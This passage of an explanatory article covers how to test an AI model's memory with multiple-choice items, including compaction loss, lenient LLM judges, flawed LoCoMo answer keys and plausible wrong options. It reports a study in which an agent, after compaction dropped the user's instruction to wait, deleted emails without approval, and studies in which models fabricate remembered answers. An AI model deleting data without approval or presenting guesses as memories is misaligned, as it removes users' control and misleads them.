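# Testing a language model's memory with multiple-choice questions and plausible wrong answers

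## What a memory test has to show, and how a multiple-choice item is built

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In ordinary use, nothing from a conversation stays in the model after the conversation ends. When an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude refers to something a user typed last month, other software has saved that information and supplied it to the model along with the new question. A memory test checks whether this worked by asking the model about one or more earlier conversations (the history) and comparing the answer with what the history contains.

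A model can produce a sensible-looking answer whether or not it remembers the information. A multiple-choice question can distinguish the two cases if the wrong answers look as likely as the right one to somebody who never saw the history, because then only stored information can favour the right one. Most of the work of building such a test goes into meeting that condition.

In an invented example, Marta tells her assistant that she moved her sister's birthday dinner from Friday to Wednesday because her sister had a choir rehearsal. In other sessions, she mentions missing a dentist's appointment because her train was late. Later, someone asks the assistant why Marta moved the dinner.

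### How a model carries a conversation forward

The simplest method is to give the model the whole transcript every time. The transcript goes into the context window, the text the model can take in at once. The window's size is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words). If the whole transcript fits, the window will include the choir rehearsal.

Long conversation histories often don't fit in a model's context window. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) drawn from long real-world conversations, measures how far back the necessary evidence lies. A window of 128,000 tokens held all the evidence for 45.3% of the memory questions, and a window of 200,000 tokens did so for 56.7%. Covering every question took nearly a million tokens. Windows of that size exist, but a model can still fail to use a fact that is inside its window. *Context Rot* (2025), a technical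 report from Chroma, a company that sells search software for AI systems, covers 18 models on deliberately easy tasks. Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the relevant passage were less similar in meaning.

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, got a much better result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 retrieved every fact they asked for from prompts holding up to 7,000 facts, which nearly filled its context window, though GPT-4o retrieved none at 3,000. The two studies probably differ because of their questions. Zahn and Chana asked about drug measurements and named the exact drug, target and assay each time, so only one line matched, whereas people are rarely that specific when they talk about something like a birthday dinner.

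When a transcript grows too long, the software usually replaces it with a summary, a step developers call compaction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and in most of its rivals. Once the token count crosses a threshold, the software sends the model the entire history with a fixed instruction to summarise it.

Summarizing loses specifics. Zahn and Chana had Claude compress 2,000 facts into a summary of about 3,000 characters, and afterwards it could answer only 40% of their questions. Repeated summarizing loses more, because each new summary starts from the last one. In a second experiment, they planted 20 unusual project rules in a long conversation. After one round of compaction 91% of the rules survived, after two rounds 62%, and after three 46%. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, calls this "summarization drift",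 in which every pass drops rarely mentioned details until only a generic version of events remains. The choir rehearsal, which Marta mentioned once, could be lost this way.

A summary's purpose also affects what it keeps. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, point out that compaction software gives priority to continuing the current task. They inserted standing instructions from the user into long sessions, and on average only 17% of the instructions remained after compaction.

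The third method is to save material outside the model and search it when a question arrives. Information can be lost at either step. Many systems save only short statements extracted from the conversation. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compared these statements with lists of what each system should have extracted. Four of the five systems whose extracts they could inspect captured fewer than 60% of the items. A developer can avoid that loss by keeping a complete record and letting the model read parts of it on demand, as *You don't need long context* (2026) proposes.

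The search can still fail. Du notes that a user's question is often a poor search query. For example, somebody who asks "Why did that crash?" needs the crash log from two sessions ago, but some other sentence may be more similar to the question. When Zahn and Chana filled a store with nearly identical facts, a search by similarity of meaning put the right one first only 20% of the time, so a search for Marta's dinner could easily return a different dinner.

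Commercial products mix these methods. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the assistant can draw on a running summary, individually saved memories and past chats, but it does not retain every detail or search the history for every response. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a similar mix of search and remembered context. An outsider who tests one of these products usually can't tell which method produced an answer. The score therefore measures the model together with its memory system, meaning whatever carries the history forward to the question. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Learning to Remember* that a system may have a long context window or a search tool and still lack reliable long-term memory.

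### Why the answer stays fluent

A model that has lost the information still writes just as well. It produces a likely continuation of the text in front of it, and most questions about everyday life have likely answers.

In *Memory GAPS*, Chauvet (2024) gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a list of 48 common words and then, in later turns of the same chat, asked for the first word, the second word and so on. The model answered with words from a different list. In one run, its answers were all edible fruits, with no repeats.

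A memory test is meant to detect recall, which means producing an answer because the memory system kept the relevant information and the model used it. A model can also fabricate an answer, building it from general knowledge or a guess at what is likely and presenting it as if remembered. The text of a fabricated answer can be identical to that of a recalled one.

Models sometimes state that they lack information instead of fabricating an answer. In Zahn and Chana's summary experiment, the model did this for all of the 60% of questions it could not answer. Chen and colleagues found more mixed results across six memory systems. On the shorter of their two datasets, 15% to 30% of answers were wrong or fabricated, depending on the system, and another 18% to 35% of questions went unanswered because the memory was missing.

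Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, helps to explain the spread. Kwon led models to a wrong total on a shopping sum, then gave a fresh session either an empty note or a note with the wrong total but none of the figures behind it. The two models in the main experiment always declined to answer when given the empty note, but gave a wrong number in 17% and 57% of cases when given the wrong total. Four of the eight models in a wider comparison, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, declined under both conditions. But when Kwon made the answer a required field with no way to decline, those four returned the wrong total between 72% and 100% of the time.

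These rates don't transfer directly to Marta's dinner, because a stale total differs from a half-remembered topic. But a multiple-choice question with no way to decline is also a compulsory field, so a model that admits ignorance in free text may well pick an option when it has to.

A model with partial memory can also fail to notice that anything is missing. Wang and colleagues asked an AI agent (a model that can carry out actions with software tools) to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until instructed. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterward. In 28 of those 30, the summary had dropped the instruction, and the agent carried on with an account of the task that was still coherent.

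### Three systems and one question

Suppose three assistants get the question about Marta's dinner. The first has a stored note that she moved it from Friday to Wednesday because of her sister's choir rehearsal, and it answers from that note.

The second has kept only the topic. Its summary records that Marta was planning a birthday dinner for her sister and changed the day. From this the model can write that Friday clashed with something in her sister's schedule, which happens to be true but is not specific.

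The third system has kept nothing, but the question mentions a sister, a dinner and a change of plan, which is enough for it to make up an answer about a scheduling conflict. That answer will read much like the second system's, and a lenient grader could pass both.

A better model would not fix the second system. *KVMem* (2026) explains that if two different histories are reduced to the same summary, the model receives the same text in both cases and cannot tell them apart. Another Marta might have moved the dinner because the restaurant had no free table, and her summary could be word for word the same. Let *p* be the probability that the system answers "choir rehearsal" and *q* the probability that it answers "no free table". Since the input is identical, *p* and *q* are the same for both women. They cannot add up to more than 1, so the system's average accuracy over the two cases, (*p*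 + *q*)/2, cannot exceed one half. If four equally common reasons all lead to the same summary, the maximum is a quarter.

So a memory test has to show that the answer depends on what Marta said. If she had given a different reason, a system with recall would have given a different answer, while the other two would still have mentioned scheduling conflicts.

### The parts of a multiple-choice item

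Test-writers call a multiple-choice question an item. The question part is the stem, the correct option is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. An item for Marta might have the stem "Why did Marta move her sister's birthday dinner?" and these options:

- A. The restaurant had no free table.
- B. Her sister had a choir rehearsal.
- C. Her sister had to work late.
- D. Marta had a dentist's appointment.

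The key is B. The first system can pick it from its note. The second and third have to guess, and if all four reasons fit equally well, they will be right about one time in four. The vague answer about a clash of schedules, which worked for them in free text, now fits B, C and D. Option D uses something Marta mentioned in another session, so a system that kept fragments of the history and joined them wrongly may choose it.

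*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a school test, Frederick Kelly's Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914. The US Army adopted the format for intelligence testing in 1917, and automatic scoring later helped it spread. The paper describes distractors as plausible-sounding wrong answers meant to test misunderstandings. That suits a physics exam, where a good distractor is the answer a confused pupil would arrive at. But Marta's assistant has no misconception about choirs to test, so a memory test needs contextually plausible distractors. These are wrong options that, to a reader without the history, fit the person, the situation and the question as well as the key does.

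Psychologists call picking out the right answer from among others recognition, and it is generally easier than recall. Chauvet's experiment copied one by the psychologist Endel Tulving, in which people studied a list of words and were then tested on some of them. They correctly said that a word had been on the list 78% of the time. Other participants were given the same words as cues for naming an item from the list, and succeeded 69% of the time, even though the cue was itself a correct answer. A multiple-choice item measures recognition, so a right choice is somewhat weaker evidence of memory than a right answer produced unaided.

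Chauvet's results for the language model also show why such scores shouldn't be interpreted on their own. Later in the chat, the model classed 46% of the studied words as belonging to the list. This isn't evidence of even a weak memory, because the model also accepted between 41% and 50% of the words that had never been on the list.

### Two meanings of "distractor"

Researchers on AI memory use "distractor" in two senses, occasionally within one paper. In *CUE-Mem*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write questions with one correct answer and three distractors, the test-writer's term for plausible wrong answers. They also hide clues about a user in the background of photographs "among distractors", meaning household clutter.

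Other work often uses "distractor" for material in the history. In *UTILMEM* (Qing, Shi and Vosoughi, 2026), distractors are entire conversations that share keywords with the relevant ones but have no bearing on the question. *MemOps* (2026) adds an average of 5.7 "context-level distractors" per sample, which are short passages close in meaning to the target. Chroma reserves the term for text that is on the right topic but doesn't answer the question, and calls unrelated text irrelevant content. Chen and colleagues use "distractor memories" for false statements about the user that the assistant makes and the user does not confirm.

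It is safer to use "distractor" only for a wrong option and "filler conversation" for irrelevant or misleading material in the history, because the two make a test hard in different ways. Fifty filler conversations about other family dinners would make Marta's remark harder to find, and would probably lower the score of any system that has to search for it. But a model with no history could still guess the choir rehearsal if the other three options were implausible, such as an earthquake or a royal visit. When a paper advertises difficult distractors, it is worth checking whether they are in the answer options or in the history.

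## What a free-form answer can and cannot show

A free-form test lets the model answer in its own words and compares the result with a reference answer. If the model replies that Marta's sister had a choir rehearsal, it did not get the choir from the question.

Multiple-choice questions lack this advantage, so they make sense only when a model can pass a free-form question without remembering the fact, either because it guesses correctly or because the grader accepts an answer too vague to count.

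### Guessing without options

A model with no options to choose from often guesses badly or doesn't guess. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) asked four models 1,000 questions about users' preferences without giving the models any history. One question asked which multi-course dining style the user enjoys (the answer was kaiseki, a Japanese style). GPT-4o-mini passed 2.7% of the questions, the highest rate of the four, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet passed 0.4%.

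These low rates support the use of free-form tests, but they are probably due in large part to models declining to answer. Some of the questions needed only a yes or no, and a model that always said yes would have passed the one about whether the user enjoys virtual-reality games. Kwon's experiment with stale totals also suggests that a system that has kept a little of the history may guess more often than one that has kept none.

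The pass rate also varied with the type of fact. GPT-4o-mini passed 1.2% of the time when a preference contradicted the stereotype of the user. For emotional preferences, the pass rate without history reached 9.0%, which Feng and colleagues attribute to sympathetic stock replies that happened to match the reference answer.

Models guess much more freely when the task invites it. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026), in *The Personalization Mirage*, gave 12 models three facts about a user and set them six writing tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then sorted every claim about the user into one of four classes:

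- grounded, if it restated one of the three facts
- reasonable, if it went one common-sense step further
- stereotype, if it relied on what people of that kind are usually like
- fabricated, if it had no basis at all

Sun and colleagues call the last two classes over-inference. Between 35% and 49% of claims were over-inferences, depending on the model, with a mean of 41.6%. The rate also varied by task, from 27% for concrete tasks such as the gift to 59% for imaginative ones such as the apartment.

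Nobody can describe a stranger's apartment from three facts, so these rates don't apply to a direct question about Marta's dinner. They do show how readily a model fills gaps with personal detail. The classes also depend only on the evidence the model had, so a claim classed as fabricated can still be true, and would then earn a point in a memory test.

Asking a model which of its claims are guesses doesn't reliably identify them. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, marked 13.0% of its own claims as over-inference, while the separate judge marked 48.7%. Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to show the most, but this pattern is uncertain with so few models.

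### Vague answers and word counts

A vague answer such as "there was a scheduling conflict" fits several of Marta's possible reasons, so whether it earns a point depends on the grader.

A program that counts shared words is a cheap and consistent grader, but it can give a correct answer a low score because of its phrasing. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference with the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the reference is "Sweden". The answer "Sweden" scores 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40. The paper also reports that changing only the instructions for phrasing answers raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9% on LoCoMo, a widely used benchmark of long simulated conversations between two people.

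Most developers of memory systems therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that compares each answer with the reference and returns a verdict. The judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it must also decide how far an answer may differ from the reference and still count as correct. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) accepts a very loose match on a LoCoMo question about the setback Melanie faced in October 2023. The reference says that she got hurt and had to take a break from pottery, while the memory system answered that she had been in a serious car accident on a family road trip to the Grand Canyon. The paper defends this answer as correct on the grounds that both texts describe the same injury. But the answer mentions neither an injury nor pottery, and a reader with only the two texts couldn't tell whether they concern the same event.

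### The instruction to be generous

Many LoCoMo evaluations use the same judge instructions, which come from Mem0, a memory system published in 2025. The instructions tell the judge to grade generously and count an answer as correct "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer" (the reference answer).

*Cognis* (2026) reprints an example from the prompt, in which someone asks what they got on their last trip to Hawaii and the gold answer is a shell necklace. The answer "you got a souvenir" would pass under a literal reading of the instruction.

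The same wording also appears in *Latent Personal Memory* (June 2026), *ERSkill* (August 2026) and *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (October 2026). *Latent Personal Memory* says the aim is to be lenient about surface form, such as wordiness, paraphrase and date formats. That aim is sensible, but an instruction to accept anything on the same topic goes far beyond it.

Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested how often the judge accepts wrong answers. The company generated on-topic but deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions that published evaluations normally use. It graded them with GPT-4o-mini and the judge prompt from those evaluations, and the judge accepted 62.81% of them.

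The judge caught about 89% of answers that gave a wrong name or date, but it was much worse at catching vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail. According to the audit, a memory system produces this kind of vague answer when it finds the right conversation but extracts nothing specific from it. Marta's second assistant, whose summary kept only the topic, would score well with such a judge.

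Penfield sells software that gives AI assistants a persistent memory, so it competes with some of the developers whose LoCoMo scores it questions. G2's software-review listing, *Penfield Memory*, shows a free trial and a paid plan. But the company published its method and scripts, so anyone who doubts the figure can rerun the test.

### Why human checks look so much better

The same prompt looks far better when people check its grading of ordinary answers. In *REMem*, Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2026) graded 100 randomly chosen LoCoMo answers by hand and compared their grades with those of an LLM judge using Mem0's instructions. The grades matched on 93 answers. The judge accepted five wrong answers, which contained incomplete lists or mistakes about time, and rejected two valid paraphrases. Its grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the human grades, compared with 0.55 for F1.

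Both findings can hold because overall agreement depends heavily on how many answers were right. In the REMem sample, 71 of the 100 answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the humans 71 times. Only the 29 wrong answers test for leniency. The judge accepted five of those, or 17%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 35%.

The wrong answers also differed in kind from Penfield's. Shu and colleagues separately examined 100 of their system's LoCoMo errors. In the largest group (46%), the system had found the right area but picked the wrong detail. For example, it named Catan as Nate's favourite video game when the reference answer was Xenoblade Chronicles. Penfield's judge usually caught specific errors like this one.

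Suppose instead that all 29 wrong answers had been vague and the judge had accepted 63% of them. The same judge would then have agreed with the humans on about 80 in 100 answers, down from 93. A paper that reports only overall agreement can't rule this out.

*EdgeMem* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which a strict judge and a generous one both graded 20,013 answers. The generous judge, GPT-4o-mini with a prompt derived from Mem0's, accepted 17.7% of the answers that the strict judge rejected and rejected only 0.1% of those it accepted. If vague answers pass 63% of the time and specific errors 11%, as in Penfield's audit, a 17.7% pass rate implies that about one in eight wrong answers was vague. This estimate is rough because the strict judge also makes mistakes, but it suggests that these systems' wrong answers were usually specific.

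*EdgeMem* also found that the systems ranked in the same order under both judges. Leniency may not matter much to someone who only wants to know which of two systems did better, at least if both are equally prone to vague answers. It matters more to someone who reads a score of 75% as meaning that the system remembered three quarters of the facts.

Judges can also be too harsh. In *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators checked 3,768 verdicts on LoCoMo answers and agreed with 92.2% of them. In nearly all the mistakes, the judge had rejected a correct answer, often because of a difference in form. In *MemLens* (2026), a benchmark that includes images, the judge was more often too lenient. On questions that a fixed rule could also grade, it accepted a wrong answer in 5.4% of cases and rejected a right one in 1.0%.

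Changing the judge can shift a score by more than the improvement many papers claim. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model and DeepSeek v3.2 graded the same 8,985 answers and agreed on 87.9%. Sonnet passed 1,029 answers that DeepSeek failed, and the reverse happened only 54 times, so DeepSeek's scores were roughly 8 to 12 percentage points lower.

### Stricter grading

Tighter instructions to the judge can remove much of the vagueness. LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about a user's past chats with an assistant, uses a judge prompt under which an answer with only part of the required information is wrong (reprinted in *StateTree*, 2026). *APDMem* (2026) reports that one of its authors graded 120 answers without seeing this judge's verdicts and agreed with it on 119.

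That is an impressive result, but the sample deliberately included extra answers that the judge had marked wrong. This is a good way to find correct answers that the judge rejected, but a worse way to find wrong answers that it accepted, because the sample contained fewer answers marked correct.

*Beyond Memory Construction* (Cai, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge limited to "correct" and "incorrect" tends to accept vague answers that partly overlap with the reference. Its judge chooses among four labels: correct, partially correct, incorrect, and insufficient, which is for answers too vague or evasive to verify. Only "correct" earns a point. "There was a scheduling conflict" should then be labelled partially correct or insufficient, and score nothing. However, the prompt still includes instructions to be "reasonably generous" and to accept an answer that expresses the same "core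 fact/topic", so some ambiguity remains.

The number of labels may matter less than the judge's instructions. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) keeps two labels but tells the judge to fail an answer that is "too vague to be considered equivalent to the reference answer". This instruction addresses the weakness in Mem0's prompt.

Anyone who builds a free-form test can check the judge as Penfield did, by writing one set of vague answers and another with wrong names and dates, having the judge grade both, and reporting the two acceptance rates separately. Checking randomly chosen answers is still useful for finding correct answers that the judge rejects.

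Even a perfect judge can't tell a lucky guess from a remembered answer. If Marta had moved the dinner because her sister had to work, a model with no access to the history might guess that reason, and the judge would be right to accept it.

### How much a pass is worth

The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how often a system passes when it remembers and how often it passes when it is guessing. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

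P(pass | recall) / P(pass | guess)

If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and a pass is no evidence either way. To get the odds of recall after a pass, a tester can multiply their odds before seeing the answer by the ratio. If they thought recall and guessing equally likely and the ratio is 3, they should now think recall three times as likely as guessing, a probability of 75%.

The table applies this to three kinds of question. The figures are illustrative, and the assumed pass rate for a system with recall is 95% in all three rows.

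| Question | Pass rate when guessing | A pass favours recall by | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer, lenient judge | 63% | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| Multiple choice, 30% guessing floor | 30% | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| Free answer, exact arbitrary detail | 1% | 95 to 1 | 99% |

The guessing floor is a model's accuracy when it sees the questions and options but not the history. The 63% comes from Penfield's audit and is close to a worst case, because it applies to a system that always answers vaguely when it doesn't know. If a guesser's answers were all wrong and passed only 17% of the time, as the wrong answers in the REMem sample did, the ratio would be 5.6 to 1. A free-form answer would then be better evidence than the multiple-choice item, even with Mem0's lenient prompt.

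The third row covers details with many possible values and no likely one, such as a booking reference. For these, a correct free-form answer is much stronger evidence of recall than a correct multiple-choice answer, and better distractors can't close the gap. A system that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a correct choice favors recall over guessing by at most 4 to 1, even if recall never fails. (The ratio could be higher if the wrong options were so attractive that guessers did worse than chance.) Under the table's assumptions, a single item would need 100 options to reach 95 to 1.

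If the guesses are independent, the ratios multiply, so four multiple-choice hits are slightly stronger evidence than one exact detail. It would take about twelve passes from the lenient judge to match that detail. But guesses about one person are rarely independent. A model that correctly guesses that Marta's sister is a keen singer may then get several related questions right.

The 95 to 1 ratio also depends on the detail being as hard to guess as the tester thinks. If guessers get it right 5% of the time, the ratio drops to 19 to 1. A strict judge that rejected one correct answer in five would lower the 95 to 1 ratio only to 80 to 1, so for this kind of question it is better to grade too strictly than too generously.

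A failed free-form answer is harder to interpret than a correct answer about an exact detail, because the model may have the information and not use it. In 18% of the errors that Shu and colleagues examined, the system had retrieved the evidence but still answered that no information was available. A multiple-choice question with no option to decline would have forced it to choose, and might have shown that it had the information.

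Much of what people tell an assistant contains no exact, arbitrary detail to ask about. Marta's reason for moving the dinner, for example, is one of a fairly small number of likely ones, and it can be worded in many acceptable ways. A free-form test of it therefore needs a judge that can tell a paraphrase from an evasive answer. In a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to compare two letters, but the person who writes the wrong options has to make the difficult judgement instead.

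## Choosing facts that cannot be guessed

Building a multiple-choice test starts with choosing which facts to ask about. A good fact was stated in the history, supports a question with exactly one correct answer, and could easily have been different. Test-writers are most likely to overlook the last condition, because even a true, clearly stated fact can be what anyone would have guessed.

In a simple example from *ConvoMem Benchmark* (Pakhomov, Nijkamp and Xiong, 2025), a user mentions that their daughter Emma has a place at Stanford to study computer science, and the memory question asks which university she is attending. A model that has forgotten the conversation will probably still guess Stanford fairly often, so a right answer is weak evidence of memory. Asking for her subject wouldn't help much, since computer science is also a common guess.

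### Twenty guesses per fact

A fact's guessability is hard to judge once you know the answer, so it is better to measure it. The tester gives a model the exact stem, with no history and no options, and asks for its best guess 20 times, each time in a fresh session. The instructions should require a guess, because many models otherwise decline. Random sampling should stay on, or the model may return the same answer 20 times. The screening model should be about as capable as the models to be tested, because a weaker model will let through facts that a stronger one would guess.

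Here is how this might look for Marta's dinner. The counts are invented.

| Stem | Answer | Correct guesses out of 20 | Other guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the occasion for the dinner Marta planned for her sister? | A birthday | 16 | Graduation 3, engagement 1 |
| To which day did Marta move the dinner planned for Friday? | Wednesday | 1 | Saturday 12, Thursday 4, Sunday 3 |
| Why did Marta move her sister's birthday dinner? | Choir rehearsal | 0 | Work 9, illness 5, travel 4, no free table 2 |

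The birthday has to go. The other two facts can stay, and the wrong guesses are worth keeping as material for wrong options.

Twenty guesses give only a rough estimate of how often the model can guess a fact. If all twenty are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper limit). A reasonable rule is to drop any fact that the model guesses correctly three or more times. This rule would keep a fact with a true guess rate of 30% only about 4% of the time, and would drop one with a rate of 5% about 8% of the time.

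The screen also doesn't measure how often a model would pick the choir rehearsal from a list, so the finished items must be tested separately without the history.

Screening out guessable facts makes the test less representative, because much of what people tell an assistant is ordinary, and a memory system may retain ordinary facts better or worse than surprising ones. Screening is usually still worth doing, because a correct answer about an ordinary fact doesn't show whether the system remembered it or guessed.

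### Stems that give the answer away

The third stem in the table mentions a birthday dinner, so a model that sees it before the first stem can copy the answer to the first from it. Other leaks are less obvious. "Which of her sister's hobbies clashed with the dinner?" doesn't mention a choir, but it rules out work, illness and travel, and a choir is a fairly common hobby. The 20 guesses would probably expose this, as long as the tester repeats them whenever the wording changes.

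A question's stem can help a reader guess the answer. *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tests memory with long invented case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. One question asks which happened first, a phone signal recorded at a hotel or a detective's check of a suspect's alibi. Four of the six options name neither event, so a reader without the case file can discard them. Choosing between the other two is also easy, because detectives usually check alibis after the events they are investigating.

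People can also look for leaks. For *MemCog* (2026), two annotators reviewed 125 test instances. Among other things, they checked whether the user's message gave away the information the system was supposed to remember, and they found no case where it did.

### Memory mixed with reasoning

Some questions have answers that nobody stated in the conversation. Petrov, Gusak and colleagues (2026) criticise LoCoMo and LongMemEval for including such questions in *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*. One LoCoMo question asks what John's financial status might be, and the reference answer is "Middle-class or wealthy". The evidence is John's remark that his kids have so much while others don't. Another asks whether Caroline would be likely to have Dr. Seuss books on her shelf. She had said only that she owned lots of children's books, including classics.

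A system could store both remarks word for word and still fail these questions, or lose them and guess correctly. Petrov and colleagues have an interest in making this argument, because they build a memory system that stores facts as database-like records, and a test of plain lookup suits it. Their own tests also require some reasoning, since one involves working out what people owe each other after a series of shared lunches. But the two LoCoMo examples support their point.

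An experiment in *MemStrata* (Yadav, 2026) suggests how much general knowledge can raise a memory score. Yadav took the 96 LoCoMo questions that may need such knowledge and added an instruction clarifying that the model could use it. All four memory systems gained between 6 and 9 percentage points, although the stored evidence stayed the same. Yadav ran the experiment only once, so some of the gain may be chance.

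One reason to ask such questions anyway is that people want assistants to draw inferences. Pakhomov and colleagues describe a user who mentions a broken ankle and weeks later asks for ideas for a relaxing weekend. Suggesting a hike would fail that user, whether the assistant lost the information about the ankle or didn't connect it to the request. A test can include such cases as long as it scores them separately. Hu and colleagues, for example, use one task for concrete facts, such as a user's pet, and another for habits that emerge only over several sessions.

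Pakhomov and colleagues set a useful standard for the plain memory questions, requiring that a model can answer them reliably when given the evidence. A tester can check this with an oracle-evidence run, which gives the model each question with only the passages that contain the answer. If the model still fails, the item is testing something other than memory, or its answer key is wrong.

Moharir and colleagues designed their benchmark to test reasoning as well as memory. Given only the relevant passages, two models answered 38.4% of the questions correctly on average. They averaged 58.9% when the same evidence came as structured data instead of prose. A wrong answer on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence by itself that the system failed to remember.

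### Facts that changed

The question "Which day did Marta choose for the dinner?" has two defensible answers, because she chose Friday first and Wednesday later. The stem has to specify her first or later choice.

Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, write up to three kinds of question about a single fact: what is true now, what was true at an earlier point, and how it changed. For Marta these could be:

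- On which day will the dinner take place, according to Marta's latest message?
- For which day did Marta first plan the dinner?
- How did the day of the dinner change?

All 13 systems that Long and colleagues tested did worst on questions about change. Early in the history, Gemini 3 Flash, given the whole history to read, correctly answered 66.0% of questions about the current state but only 31.5% of those about change. Late in the history, it correctly answered 39.7% and 11.0%. A question about change also requires the model to put several facts in order, so the first two kinds of question are cleaner tests of whether it remembered one fact.

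The test-writer also needs to search the rest of the history for later mentions of the fact. If Marta moved the dinner again three sessions later, an answer key based on the first conversation is out of date.

### Keys that no memory could match

A wrong answer in the key is worse than a guessable fact because it penalises systems that remember correctly. Penfield Labs, which also found LoCoMo's judge lenient, audited the benchmark's reference answers and found errors that corrupt scores in 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%).

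In one question, the reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker in the conversation says only "this beauty", and the photo's caption reads "a red sports car". The car's name appears only in the search phrase an annotator used to find the stock photo, and no memory system receives that phrase. In another question, somebody speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", but the reference answer gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong person.

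A system that remembered everything and answered accurately would therefore score about 93.6% if the grader applied all 99 errors in the answer key. A higher score against the uncorrected key must come from lenient grading or from giving the same wrong answers.

The Ferrari would be an even bigger problem in a multiple-choice test. If the options were four makes of car, a system that remembered only a red sports car, which is all there was to remember, would have to guess. Ferrari is the obvious guess, so the item would reward guessing, which it was supposed to exclude.

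Petrov and colleagues cite the 6.4% estimate and say they had found many of the errors before reading it. Yadav had GPT-5.5 check each LoCoMo reference answer against the full conversation and then regrade one system's answers. The system's score rose from 78.25% to 90.91%, while the same procedure on LongMemEval raised the score only from 92.6% to 95.0%. The LoCoMo increase probably overstates the errors, because Yadav found that GPT-5.5 had also accepted some incomplete answers. It still suggests that many more of LoCoMo's reference answers are incomplete or open to dispute than the 99 that Penfield lists.

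Errors at this rate can change how systems rank. According to Stanford AI Lab, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but rose to second place after the flawed questions were revised.

### Fixing the answer before writing the text

Most of LoCoMo's errors are of a kind that arises when someone reads a finished conversation and works out the answers afterwards. Moharir and colleagues reverse the order:

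1. A program generates a timeline of events, people and pieces of evidence, and records which depend on which.
2. The program derives the questions and their keys from this record.
3. A language model turns each entry into prose, with instructions to include every listed fact and add no others.
4. The program checks that the names, times and identifiers in the prose match the record, and any entry that fails goes back for rewriting.

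The language model also polishes the questions and edits the wrong options, but it never decides which option is right. This process should catch a problem like the Ferrari one, because a car model that was in the record but missing from the prose should fail the fourth step.

The answer keys seem to be accurate. Three annotators from a larger pool answered each of 200 sampled questions without seeing the key, and the majority answer matched the key on 173. Other annotators then reviewed the remaining 27. They judged seven ambiguous but found no wrong keys, whereas a sample with LoCoMo's error rate would contain about 13. However, the annotators saw only the passages that supported each answer, so they would have missed anything contradictory that the language model had written elsewhere in the case file, as Moharir and colleagues acknowledge.

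The same method would work for Marta. The record could have fields for the original day, the new day and the reason, and the program could draw the reason at random from a list of eight. This protects against guessing as well as wrong keys. A model that always answers "choir rehearsal" will be right about one time in eight, and no other guessing strategy can do better on average unless the stem or the options contain a hint.

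### What invented lives cost

That guarantee depends on drawing the facts at random. If a language model invents them, it will tend to choose likely ones, and another language model will tend to guess them. Emma's place at Stanford may well have been chosen this way. Pakhomov and colleagues warn that synthetic data contains patterns that models can exploit.

A program that uses a fixed set of templates also produces patterns. Moharir and colleagues constructed their questions carefully, but still had to set aside 190 of the 1,604 because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the case file.

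Drawing facts at random creates the opposite problem, because the facts can contradict each other. A program might give Marta's sister a choir rehearsal in one session and have her complain in another that she can't stand singing. A model that detects the contradiction might reject the correct answer, making the item harder for reasons unrelated to memory.

Mixing sources is also risky. Pakhomov and colleagues criticise LongMemEval for taking its filler conversations from other benchmarks, because a system might find the relevant conversation by its style.

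Real conversations avoid these problems but are harder to get and use. *MemUse* (2026) uses real conversations with identifying details removed, and has 316 questions about 72 moments, compared with 75,336 questions in the synthetic ConvoMem. Nobody can choose the facts of a real life at random, so the 20 guesses also matter more for real conversations than for generated histories.

*We Are What We Remember* (2026) bases its scenarios on a month of real exchanges between users and fictional characters, but the model that writes the test dialogues never sees the original chats. A tester could do something similar with Marta by borrowing the outline of a real conversation about a rearranged dinner and choosing the day and the reason at random. Someone would still have to check that the details are consistent, for example that the sister likes to sing.

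## Writing wrong options that fit the conversation

A wrong option in a memory test has to seem as likely as the correct answer to a reader who hasn't seen the conversation history, and plainly false to one who has.

A wrong option must be both false and plausible, and it is easy to meet one condition without the other. An earthquake didn't make Marta move the dinner, but nobody would choose that answer. "Her sister was busy that evening" is plausible, but it is also true, because her sister had choir rehearsal. There are five good sources of options that meet both conditions, and each tests for a different memory failure.

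### Where to find wrong options

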